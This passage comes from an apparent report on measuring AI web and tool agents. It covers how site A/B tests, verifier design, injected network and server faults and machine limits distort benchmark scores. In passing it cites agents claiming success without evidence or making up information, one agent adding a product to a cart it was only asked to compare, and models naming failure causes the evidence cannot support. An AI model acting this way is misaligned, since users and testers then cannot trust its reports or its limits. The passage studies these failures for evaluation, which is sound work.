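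This method had problems on hotel sites. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, tested 16 shopping and travel sites in spring 2014. On Expedia, the control's results never matched its twin's, but day after day they matched those of some browsers with quite different settings. The researchers suspected that Expedia was sorting visitors into A/B groups by cookie, and checked this with a browser that deleted its cookies after every request. That browser landed in one group 62% of the time, in a second 21% and in a third 9%, and about 7% of its results matched none of the three.

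The groups differed enough to affect an agent. More than 60% of the results in the third group differed from those in the others, and two of the groups put more expensive hotels near the top. The accounts stayed in the same groups for about three weeks, until their assignments changed on 21 April for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. Expedia confirmed that it ran extensive A/B tests.

The researchers found this structure because they compared many browsers. One pair of twins couldn't have revealed it. If both had landed in the first group, they would have matched perfectly and the site would have seemed free of noise. Before a test, agent testers could similarly have a simple script make the same hotel search from every account, then group the accounts by their results. The script would miss any variant that appears only later, such as a different payment form.

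Control accounts are harder to use with an agent than with an auditor's script. The script makes the same search every time, so different results must come from the site. Two copies of an agent may click on different things even if the site treats them identically.

One way around this is to compare pairs of runs from the same account with pairs from separate accounts. For two independent runs with the same success rate *p*, the chance that one succeeds and the other fails is 2p(1 − p), twice the variance. In the calendar example, two runs have different outcomes with probability 2 × 0.17 = 0.34 if they come from the same account, and 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 if they come from separate accounts. Half the difference, 0.04, is the part of the variance that comes from the A/B test.

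The tester doesn't need to know which variant any account has, or even that a test is running. But telling disagreement rates of 34% and 42% apart, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 570 pairs of each kind, or nearly 2,300 runs. Two runs in the same account must also happen at different times so they don't interfere with each other. If the site changes in between, the two runs will disagree more often, and the estimate for the A/B test will be too low.

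Comparisons between accounts cannot detect an environmental bias that all the accounts share. If a site slows every automated browser equally, the comparison will show no difference between the accounts.

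## Can the record of a run show who caused the failure?

A trajectory can show that a login wall stopped an agent, but it usually can't show why a button did nothing or that other visitors got a different calendar. Several groups have built verifiers that try to identify the cause of a failure as well as record it. The most detailed one for websites is the Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, published in April 2026. It gives each run two scores.

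### One login wall, two scores

The outcome score answers the usual yes-or-no question of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the agent acted, given what the environment allowed. It comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth a certain number of points:

process score = points earned / points available

Suppose an agent is asked to add a particular face wash to an online shop's cart. The rubric gives 3 points for finding the product, 3 for choosing the right size and 4 for adding it to the cart. The agent finds the right product and size and clicks "Add to cart", but a login page appears. It has no password, so it stops and reports the problem. Under Rosset and colleagues' rules, it earns all 10 points, for a process score of 1.0, but the outcome is a failure because the cart is empty. If it had chosen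 the wrong size, its process score would be 0.7.

The rules divide causes into those the agent could control and those it couldn't:

| Uncontrollable (no points lost) | Controllable (points lost) |
|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs, login walls without credentials, site outages | Choosing the wrong product, place, person or service |
| A discontinued product or closed business | Faulty reasoning |
| Sold-out items, no reservations on the requested date | Claiming success without evidence, or making up information |
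| No search results that meet every requirement | Giving up after one failed attempt |
| | Ignoring available filters or skipping required steps |

The uncontrollable causes include more than environmental noise. A discontinued product makes every run fail, which is a fault in the task, and a sold-out hotel is a fact the agent should report. Excusing the agent is fair in all these cases, but counting the excused runs does not give the number of disturbances.

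An agent gets full credit for a blocked run only if it reports the obstacle clearly. Two agents that meet the same login wall can therefore get different process scores. An agent that finds another way to a correct result passes on both scores.

### From rubric to diagnosis

The Universal Verifier works through a run in seven stages, most of which use an AI model:

1. **It writes the rubric from the task alone, before seeing the run.** In an early version, a single call to the model both wrote and scored the rubric, and the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done.
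2. **It rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion and keeps the best few for each.** A CAPTCHA at step 12 can then still count as evidence in a run of 50 steps.
3. **It describes the evidence and decides which criteria apply.** One task asks for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, if there is one. If there isn't, the price criterion drops out of both the points earned and the points available.
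4. **It scores the rubric twice,** first from the agent's actions and statements, and then with the screenshots, which take precedence.
5. **It looks for side effects.** One agent was asked only to compare delivery times for a coolant sensor, but it put the sensor in the cart.
6. **It decides the outcome.**
7. **It lists each failure with its step and category.** One category code, "environment failure", covers broken pages, CAPTCHAs and login walls.

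A poor rubric can produce a wrong verdict on its own. For a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, an earlier rubric included criteria for ticket prices and web links, which the user hadn't requested. The run failed with a score of 5 out of 9, but passed with 5 out of 6 when those criteria were removed.

The verifier also scores each criterion separately, so the agent doesn't lose points several times for one problem. In one task, the agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two boy bands, and then find that person's net worth. It picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for that, but it kept the points for finding Timberlake's net worth. Likewise, if a disturbance affects step 3, the agent doesn't lose points for everything that depended on that step.

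All this takes many calls to the model. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65.

### How often does it agree with people?

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of runs by the Fara-7B agent. Their own annotators labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench, and annotators managed by Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, with two people per run.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

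κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labels a run a success. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The verifier matched the human outcome labels on 81% of the internal runs and 88% of the outside runs, yet its kappa was higher on the internal runs (0.64 versus 0.58). Most of the outside runs were failures, and two judges that label most runs as failures will often agree by chance. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 47% on the internal runs and 71% on the outside runs.

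The false positive rate is the share of runs that people judged to be failures but the verifier passed:

| Verifier and its model | κ, internal | False positives, internal | κ, outside | False positives, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 0.58 | 8% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 0.26 | 40% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 0.31 | 26% |
| WebVoyager's verifier, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 0.13 | 60% |
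| WebVoyager's verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 0.36 | 28% |

Giving the older verifiers the same model as the Universal Verifier removed many of their false positives but didn't close the gap in kappa, so a verifier's design seems to matter too. The Universal Verifier has a low false positive rate partly because it is strict. It also failed 32% of the internal runs that people had passed, and 31% of the outside ones.

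The kappa of 0.58 has a weakness because it uses outcome labels that the outside annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. They had first judged each run without seeing the verifier's output. In a comparison of the two stages, kappa was only 0.39 for the first set of labels and 0.63 for the second. Of the 34 outcome judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure.

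Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had credited an agent for listing the services at a parcel shop, then noticed that no screenshot showed them. But people may also defer to a confident explanation, and no third group judged the runs, so the two effects can't be separated. On the first set of labels, the two annotators agreed with each other (0.57) more than the verifier agreed with them (0.39). This casts doubt, for outcomes in this set, on Rosset and colleagues' conclusion that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

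Process is harder to judge than outcome. The annotators' kappa was 0.36 to 0.45 for process, depending on the stage and on whether they gave a verdict or a score, and 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome. Seeing the verifier's reasoning hardly reduced their disagreements about process. People can usually see whether a booking exists, but they differ on whether two attempts at a frozen page were enough. The process score, which is meant to avoid penalizing agents for environmental failures, is therefore the less reliable of the two.

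### GPT-5's scores, and what the gap contains

When Rosset and colleagues rescored runs by an agent built on GPT-5, they counted a process score of at least 0.8 as a pass:

| Benchmark | Benchmark's own verifier | Process | Outcome | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% | 8.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% | 16.3 |
| WebTailBench | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% | 23.6 |

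It is tempting to read the last column as the share of runs that the environment ruined. On WebTailBench, that would be almost a quarter. But the gap is a difference between two totals:

gap = (share that pass only on process) − (share that pass only on outcome)

If 28% of runs passed only on process and 4% passed only on outcome, the two pass rates would differ by 24 points, which is less than the 28% that passed only on process.

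A run can also pass on process and fail on outcome when nothing disturbed it. An agent that gets everything right except the price it reports might earn 8 of 10 points, which is enough to pass on process, but it fails on outcome because the price is wrong. Conversely, an agent that loses 3 points for choosing the wrong size and then meets a CAPTCHA fails on both scores, so the gap doesn't count that CAPTCHA. Sold-out items and discontinued products also add to the gap.

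The verifier's own errors can change the gap as well. If *s* is the true success rate, the measured rate is:

measured rate = s(1 − false negative rate) + (1 − s)(false positive rate)

With the error rates from the internal set, GPT-5's true rates on WebTailBench would be about 83% for process and 58% for outcome, a gap of 25 points. With the error rates from the outside set, they would be 85% and 52%, a gap of 33 points. Both calculations assume that the verifier errs as often on GPT-5's runs as on Fara-7B's.

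A better estimate would count the runs whose diagnosis includes "environment failure". The verifier assigns that code, but the paper's table of failures per run groups it with arithmetic mistakes and skipped steps under "Execution & Strategy".

### Which failure came first?

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the step at which a run became unrecoverable. A model writes checks based on the agent's tool descriptions, any written policy and the steps so far. For example, if an agent reports 11 T-shirt options, a check recounts them in the shop's data. A second model reads the list of failed checks, names the first failure from which the agent never recovered, and assigns it one of nine causes.

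Two of the causes are mainly environmental. "Guardrails Triggered" means a safety policy or an access restriction blocked the agent, and "System Failure" means the agent couldn't connect to something it needed. Human annotators reviewed 44 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents that handles web and file tasks. They attributed 20.5% of the runs to guardrails, 2.3% to system failure, and 34.1% to misreading a tool's output.

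These 44 runs come from Who&When, the collection in which a content filter crashed 26 of 58 runs by the team with a web surfer and a coder. At that rate, about 20 of the 44 would have crashed, yet the annotators blamed guardrails in only nine. The rule of blaming the first unrecoverable failure can explain the difference. In one run, the orchestrator wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF, and a filter stopped the run much later, at step 51. The annotators blamed the false assumption, while AgentRx identified the filter as the cause.

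AgentRx named the right cause in 46% of the Magentic-One runs and found the exact step in 36% at best. It did better on short runs by an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud services, naming the right cause in 66% and finding the exact step in 83%. Even in those runs, it could miss a fault in the environment. One query failed because the service it was sent to had a fault, but most of the checks concerned how the agent had written the query, which steered the judge towards blaming the agent.

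Kar and colleagues use a similar rule about order in a simpler verifier, whose verdict is "correct", "incorrect" or "website failure". Timeouts, blank pages, server errors and CAPTCHAs count as website failures, but the verdict is "incorrect" if the agent made a fundamental mistake before encountering one.

Other rules produce very different counts. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains agents on live websites, inspected 100 failed runs and attributed 51 to access and environment problems. *BrowserForge* (2026) sorted 100 runs on Online-Mind2Web, most of them failures, and put only nine under access blocking. Blocking rates may have differed between the two sets of runs, and access blocking is the narrower category. But BrowserForge's method also counts a block only if the agent's reasoning mentions one. If a page blocks an agent without notice and the agent keeps clicking, the method records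 repeated clicking rather than a block.

### Allowing reviewers to say "unclear"

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models judged every run. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The reviewers could blame the agent, the benchmark's verifier or a broken task (which included blocked sites), or answer "unclear".

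They blamed the agent in 122 runs, the verifier in 16 and a broken task in 7, and classed 5 as unclear. Five of the seven broken tasks came from the 23 runs on AssistantBench, which uses the open web. In one of these, the agent got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. Broken tasks account for 22% of the AssistantBench runs, but with only 23 runs the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 42%.

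The answers depended heavily on the reviewer. Reviewers of the same 104 runs blamed the verifier or the task for anywhere from 7.7% of failures (one model) to 20.2% (one of the human groups). Anyone who excused such failures in a benchmark would need to state who had classified them.

Dong and colleagues also had the models judge again without the screenshots. This changed 12 of one model's verdicts and 13 of the other's. One model found 8 verifier errors instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

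### When different causes leave the same record

A stronger verifier can't recover evidence that nobody recorded. An unchanged page after a click, for example, could mean a missed click or a slow server. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two causes:

odds after seeing the record = odds before × P(record | server) / P(record | missed click)

If both causes would leave the same record equally often, the last fraction is 1 and the record doesn't help identify the cause. If one in five such failures comes from a server, a verifier that always attributes them to the agent will be right 80% of the time but will miss every server fault.

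Zhu and Pu (2026) built pairs of records like this in *TelemetrySuffBench*. They simulated office workflows in which one component passes on a reference to the wrong record, and the error appears several steps later. In some pairs, they hid fields until both versions looked identical, although different components had caused the failure. They then asked five models to name the component and the step, or to answer that the evidence was insufficient.

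On the more detailed of these identical records, Claude Opus 5 named a cause anyway in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and GPT-5.5 in 87.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. Prompting the models to rule out alternative causes before naming one reduced the rate to zero for Claude and to 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but made no difference for DeepSeek and Qwen. It also made some models decline to name a cause more often when the evidence was sufficient.

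Detecting a failure takes much less information than explaining it. When the models received only basic fields, such as event types, tool names and whether each step succeeded, they detected nearly every failure but found the step that caused it at most 0.5% of the time. They usually picked the step where the damage became visible. With the full record, their accuracy in finding the cause ranged from 33.8% to 97.2%. All the faults were simulated and came from inside the agent's own system, so these figures don't measure how well the models would recognise a faulty website.

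Even a full record often doesn't show which step caused a real failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs by three agent systems. Without rerunning anything, their best method found the decisive step in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when they removed each component's inputs and the description of the system. Rerunning the system from suspected steps, which isn't possible on a live site, raised the success rate from 30% to 33%.

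Screenshots don't show which A/B variant an agent received. If an agent fails to operate an unusual calendar, the Universal Verifier would probably treat the failure as an execution error, since nothing blocked the agent. That may be a fair judgment of the run, but the tester wouldn't know that the site had given a rival agent an easier page.

### Checking the app after the run

Some newer verifiers operate the app themselves after the agent has finished. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks the final screenshot, then earlier ones, and inspects the app only if those leave doubt. If the task was to buy a book, for instance, the verifier can open the order page.

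In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide what to check and when to stop. Across three benchmarks with resettable apps, its verdicts matched the known outcomes 74.1% of the time on average, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 given a few examples.

These checks improve the outcome score, but they provide little evidence about the cause. An empty order page proves that no purchase went through, but not whether the agent clicked the wrong button or the payment server failed. Inspecting the app can also change it, and on a live site the fault may have cleared up before the verifier runs.

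### What should testers record?

Much of the missing evidence is available while the agent is running and costs little to save:

| Question | Useful record |
|---|---|
| Did the click reach the button? | The element under the click, and the page's state before and after |
| Was the site slow or down? | The time, duration and status code of each request |
| Did the test software fail? | The reason the run ended, with any error messages |
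| What did the agent know when it acted? | The exact screenshot and text the model received, and its reply |
| Did other visitors get the same page? | A dated copy of the page from a second browser at the same moment |
| Which A/B variant did the site serve? | Cookies and page code, or the company's own assignment log |

*OpenWebRL* already covers the first and third rows. Its software records which element lies under each click, which field is active and whether the page has scrolled. It also records error messages, the browser server's response times, and whether a run ended because the agent finished, ran out of steps or lost its browser. It passes some of this information to the agent as text, so the agent can notice when a click did nothing.

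*LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark of geographic tasks in a changing world, keeps one archive of what the agent did and another of how the world changed. The model that diagnoses failures can query what public information was available at a given time and compare it with what the agent saw. A tester on Booking.com can't save the whole site, but could have a second browser make the same hotel search every few minutes. If the agent and the second browser both get an empty results page at 14:05, the site is more likely than the agent to be the cause.

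The second browser may be shown a different A/B variant, or may get through because the site has blocked only the agent. A difference between the two is still a reason not to blame the failure on the agent's sampling. Cookies and page code may contain an experiment's label, but outsiders often can't tell what it means. A tester who has saved the account, the session identifier and the exact time of each action could at least ask the company that runs the site to look up the variant.

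## What happens to scores when networks and machines are disturbed on purpose?

When an agent gets an empty results page on a live site, the tester has to guess whether the server failed. Testers can avoid this guess by causing the failure themselves. In this method, called fault injection, engineers add a known disturbance and measure its effect. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of teams of cooperating agents, gives the usual reason for using it, which is that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for on a live system.

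The agent does the same tasks with and without the fault, and the difference in success rate is the fault's effect. But the experimenter chooses how often the fault occurs, so the result can't show how much such faults lower scores in an ordinary live test.

### A proxy between the agent and the site

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds faults to existing web benchmarks through a proxy, a program that relays all traffic between the agent's browser and the websites. Encryption would normally prevent the proxy from reading or changing a page, so WAREX keeps two encrypted connections, one with the browser and one with the site, and decrypts each page in between. The browser accepts this because the testers have configured it to trust the proxy's certificate. The agent and benchmark code stays the same, and the site itself works normally.

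A settings file determines which pages fail and when. For example, the proxy can disturb the first load of a page, every third load, or a few loads chosen at random. Kara and colleagues tested three faults:

- **Network error:** the proxy waits 10 seconds and then shows an error page instead of the real one.
- **Server error:** the proxy returns code 500, which means "Internal Server Error".
- **Script delay:** the proxy holds back the page's scripts for 10 seconds, so some buttons and images are missing or don't work.

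If an agent clicks "Search" on a hotel site during a network error, it gets an error page even though the site has sent a list of hotels.

The proxy could change the results. It slows pages down, and a live site receives a connection from the proxy instead of the browser, which might affect whether the site blocks the visit. Kara and colleagues therefore also ran the agents through the proxy with no faults, and compared the results under each fault with this run, so that both included the proxy's effect. In the no-fault run, success rates were about the same as without the proxy, and runs took roughly 10% longer.

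### GPT-4o and the refresh button

The main experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three benchmarks. WebVoyager uses live sites, WebArena uses self-hosted imitation sites such as a forum and a shop, and REAL uses copies of sites such as Amazon and Uber. Each benchmark had its own agent program. In some conditions, the agent also received an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error "rather than using Google".

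| Success rate | WebVoyager | WebArena | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no fault | 42% | 12.4% | 17.0% |
| Network error | 2% | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Network error, refresh instruction | 41% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Server error | 30% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Server error, refresh instruction | 41% | 9.0% | 8.9% |

On WebVoyager, adding an instruction to refresh the page restored nearly all the success lost to network errors. A refresh helps only if the next load works, so the errors must have been brief. The agent could do the tasks but didn't refresh the page without being told to.

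WebVoyager's agent is designed to go back to Google when it meets an error or a CAPTCHA. That can work when one site has a server error, since the agent may find the answer another way, but it didn't work for network errors. Kara and colleagues suggest that the model concluded the connection was broken and reported the task as impossible. The step counts don't fit this explanation well. Runs with network errors averaged 24.4 steps out of a maximum of 30, up from 17.1 without faults, so many agents seem to have kept trying things that didn't help.

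WebArena's agent gave up early. With network errors, its average fell from 12.6 to 3.2 steps, and the refresh instruction raised it to only 6.4. Kara and colleagues propose treating a sudden drop in steps and cost as a warning that the infrastructure has failed. On WebVoyager, that warning would have missed the network errors, because both steps and token use went up.

On REAL, the instruction raised the average number of steps from 6.3 to 19.0 but didn't help the agent succeed. The agent completed four of the 112 tasks instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance.

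The results for server errors on WebVoyager are uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. The text reports a gain of 0.25% from the refresh instruction, while the table shows a rise from 30% to 41%. The 30% matches the 1.4-fold drop from the no-fault score reported in the text, so the 41% is the doubtful figure. The table gives the same 41%, and the same average of 755 output tokens, for network errors with the instruction. The other columns differ, but a copying error is possible, and that alone would be reason to repeat the network-error test, where the score recovered from 2% to 41%.

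Script delays had less consistent effects. On WebVoyager, delaying five requests per task made almost no difference, probably because the live pages load many scripts. WebArena and REAL have fewer, so each delay has a larger effect. The effect also depended on the automation tool. Agents that used Playwright did noticeably worse once delays exceeded 5 seconds, while the WebVoyager agent, which used Selenium, got worse only beyond 30 seconds. A slow site could therefore lower one agent's score but not another's, even if both used the same model.

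Developers can also train a model to recover from faults. In the journal version of *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on runs in which an agent recovered from a fault. Its recovery rate rose by 88.9% in relative terms, which could mean a rise from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%.

### From an injected fault to a live score

In the earlier model of the success rate, *c* is the chance of success without a disturbance, *q* is the chance that a run is disturbed, and *r* is the share of otherwise successful runs that survive a disturbance. Fault injection lets the tester set *q*. If every WebVoyager run in the experiment met a network error, then *q* = 1 and the score is *cr*. With *c* = 0.42, *r* is 0.02/0.42, or about 5%. The refresh instruction raises *r* to 0.41/0.42, or about 98%.

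These survival rates give a predicted score for any other frequency:

| Share of runs with a network error | Predicted score | With the refresh instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 10% | 38.0% | 41.9% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 41.5% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

The refresh instruction adds 39 points to the score if every run meets a network error, but about 4 points if one run in ten does. A result such as "from 42% to 2%" therefore depends as much on the experiment's settings as on the agent. To predict a live score, a tester has to learn from logs of live runs how often these errors really occur.

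The calculation assumes that the instruction has no effect on runs without faults. Kara and colleagues didn't test that, since they used the instruction only in runs with faults. The instruction could make an agent refresh a page that was merely slow and lose the dates it had entered.

How long a fault lasts matters as much as how often it occurs. *AgentHeal* (2026) criticises such experiments for usually assuming that the agent can get past a disturbance by waiting, retrying or dismissing it. Login walls, regional restrictions and removed pages don't go away when the agent refreshes. A 98% survival rate for brief network errors therefore doesn't predict how the same agent would do on a site that blocks it.

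Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tried to make the mix of faults less arbitrary. They studied agents that call tools directly instead of operating a website. The agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside software. To find out what goes wrong with such tools, they had an AI model classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public software projects. Explicit error messages made up 71% of the faults they could use, and 91% of the faults were permanent, lasting until someone fixed them.

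These percentages show how common each fault is relative to the others, but not how often tool calls fail, because nobody files a report when a call succeeds. Developers are also more likely to report a recurring fault than one that disappears on a second try. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe their mix as a stress test, not an estimate of ordinary conditions.

### Do newer models cope better?

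Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, tested models from 2025 on ten purpose-built websites with 149 tasks. In one condition, each click or text entry had a 35% chance of doing nothing, like a tap that a phone fails to register. Scripts checked how many intermediate goals, or checkpoints, the agent reached:

| Model | Checkpoints, no faults | Checkpoints, 35% of actions fail |
|---|---|---|
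| GPT-5.2 | 55.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3% | 51.3% |
| o4-mini | 61.4% | 54.0% |

These four models lost 12% to 18% of their fault-free scores. In WAREX, GPT-4o lost 29% to 95% of its fault-free scores to network and server errors, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. A click that does nothing leaves the agent on a working page where it can click again, while a network error replaces the page. Checkpoints also give credit for partial progress, so an agent that fails at the last step loses less than it would under a yes-or-no score.

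Computer science students reached every checkpoint in both conditions. They needed 7.0 steps on average without faults and 10.3 with them. Someone who noticed every failed action and repeated it until it worked would need about 10.8 steps (7.0/0.65), which is close to the students' average.

Agents have less room to do this because they take far more steps. An agent that needs 80 steps on the undisturbed site would need about 123 if 35% of its actions failed, but the limit was 100. The step limit may therefore explain some of the lost checkpoints, even if the agent noticed every failure.

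More recent models appear to do much better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the GAIA questions and on simulated airline customer service. It injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls, and most models did nearly as well as without them.

But the agents had to handle errors on far fewer than 20% of calls. The code that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times before returning an error to the agent, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so an error reaches the agent on only 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2%, of calls. In a task with ten calls, about 19% of runs would contain an error that the agent had to handle, compared with 89% without the automatic retries. The near-perfect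 results therefore reflect the combination of agent and retry code more than the models.

Testers on live sites use automatic retries too. The software in *OpenWebRL* repeats the first page load several times after errors such as a dropped connection, so a brief failure may never reach the agent. It can also list sites that fail repeatedly so that later training avoids them. Two agents with the same model can have very different survival rates if only one has such software.

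Iannillo and colleagues used mostly permanent faults and found a far larger effect. They tested two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three agent programs. An AI judge scored each run out of 10, and runs that crashed or timed out got 0. The average score fell from 8.08 with a proxy that added no faults to 3.23 with faults. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for the larger model.

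The size of the drop depended heavily on the task. Scores fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about video games but by only 19% on unit conversion. In one run, the agent did every conversion from memory without calling the tool, and the judge gave it 9.3 out of 10 for completing the task. A fault can't affect an agent that never uses the broken tool, so an average that includes such runs understates the harm to agents that do.

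Both studies used tool-calling agents, so neither shows how a current model would respond to an error page in a browser. Their results were opposite mostly because the faults differed in how long they lasted and how many reached the agent.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) lets the tester set the fault rate. When 15–20% of calls failed, one agent program's score fell by 7.5%, and the score of another, which reviews its own mistakes before trying again, fell by 10%. The simpler program recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the other from 35 of 52. With so few faults, chance could explain that difference. Testing at several fault rates is still more useful than testing at one, because readers can look up the result for the rate in their own logs.

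### A known fault can still be hard to notice

Even when a fault is known to have occurred, the agent may have been able to avoid the error that followed. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's booking system that reports a successful change but leaves the reservation as it was. An agent would see the old flight if it read the reservation again, but it may do so before telling the customer that the change went through, afterwards, or not at all.

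In 44 of the 1,191 analysed runs with injected faults, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it also appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the false information in 17 of these runs, and only afterwards in the other 27. Counting all 44 as cases of ignoring the evidence would be wrong, because in those 27 the agent hadn't yet seen any when it first used the information.

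The agent's choices partly determine when the evidence appears, so the same injected fault can be a different test in each run. To measure how well agents handle contradictory information, a tester has to check the order of events in the trajectory. Whether an agent should have looked for the evidence sooner is part of a wider question about when agents should be expected to cope with disturbances.

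### Changing the machine instead of the page

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of machine errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine's processor and memory. One setting guarantees the container an amount of memory, and another sets the limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the figure that Terminal-Bench recommends for the task, so a momentary spike above that figure was enough to end a run. The leaderboard's service allowed such spikes.

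Anthropic then tested six resource settings, from this strict limit to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks:

| Resources | Runs with infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strict limit | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | Not significant (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the resources removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors but did not significantly raise the score. Anthropic argues that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution. If so, excluding all crashed runs from the total would make the agent look better than it is.

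The lack of a significant gain is weak evidence for this explanation. Of the 6-point rise in the score, almost 4 points came between triple resources and no limit, so the first step added about 2. If the 3.7% of runs that no longer crashed had succeeded 55% of the time, they would also have added about 2 points. Anthropic's observation of the pattern in its data is stronger evidence, although it doesn't report how many of the crashed runs were already going wrong.

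Above three times the specified resources, scores rose by nearly 4 points, while infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points. Fewer crashes can therefore explain less than half of the gain, even if every run that avoided a crash succeeded. The extra memory also let agents use approaches that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves and succeed with much less memory.

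Anthropic set the limits and counted the errors that resulted, so 5.8% is an actual error rate for that set-up, whereas WAREX chose how often network errors occurred. But a memory limit affects both how often runs crash and which solutions are possible, so Anthropic's 6 points combine the two effects, while WAREX can attribute a drop in the score to one fault.

The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems run ten times each, having five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on coding leaderboards until the set-ups are documented and matched. It has also noticed that success rates change with the time of day, probably because its models' servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it hasn't measured this.

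Terminal-Bench has since repaired 28 of its 89 tasks, according to its notes on version 2.1 (2026). Eight had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably, and nine depended on outside software or data that had changed. The largest score increase was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, but it reflects all the repairs, including corrected instructions.

Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose settings that didn't affect the final results. Each task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors come from models refusing a task or exceeding their output limit.

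Testers on live websites could set page and task time limits in the same way, by raising them until the success rate stops changing. They would then know whether their limits were causing failures when the site was slow, though they couldn't remove the site's own delays.

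## What happens to scores when pop-ups, advertisements and layout changes are added on purpose?

Pop-ups, advertisements and layout changes alter what the agent sees and where it has to click, whereas network faults mostly leave an app's design alone. Researchers have begun to add these disturbances on purpose too. As in the network experiments, they usually use paired testing, in which the agent does each task in both a clean version of the app and a noisy one that contains the disturbance, with the same goal and success check.

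Suppose an agent attempts the same 310 tasks in a clean version and a noisy one. It solves 40 tasks only in the clean version and 20 only in the noisy one, so its success rate falls by 20/310, or 6.5 percentage points. But the agent's sampling can also change the result of a task. If the results of two clean rounds differed as often as those of the identical configurations in *WatchPoint* (11.5%), about 36 tasks would have different results. The difference between the two totals would have a standard deviation of √36 = 6 tasks, or about 2 points, so a drop of less than 4 points could easily be chance. With 116 tasks, that threshold is about 6 points.

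### Changing an app's appearance and text

Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025), in *OpenApps*, came closest to a controlled A/B test. They built six simple apps (a to-do list, calendar, messenger, map, shop and code editor) whose appearance and content they can change in a settings file. Seven agents did 15 short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs. Besides the default version, there were seven others, each of which changed one thing in all six apps:

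- **Appearance:** a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or a hard-to-read script font.
- **Content:** German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, or adversarial text such as a banner stating that the task is complete.

The verifier compares the app's data with the target state, so it can't reject a correct run because a label has changed. A difference between versions must come from the agent's response to the change, or from chance. These are the success rates of five of the agents:

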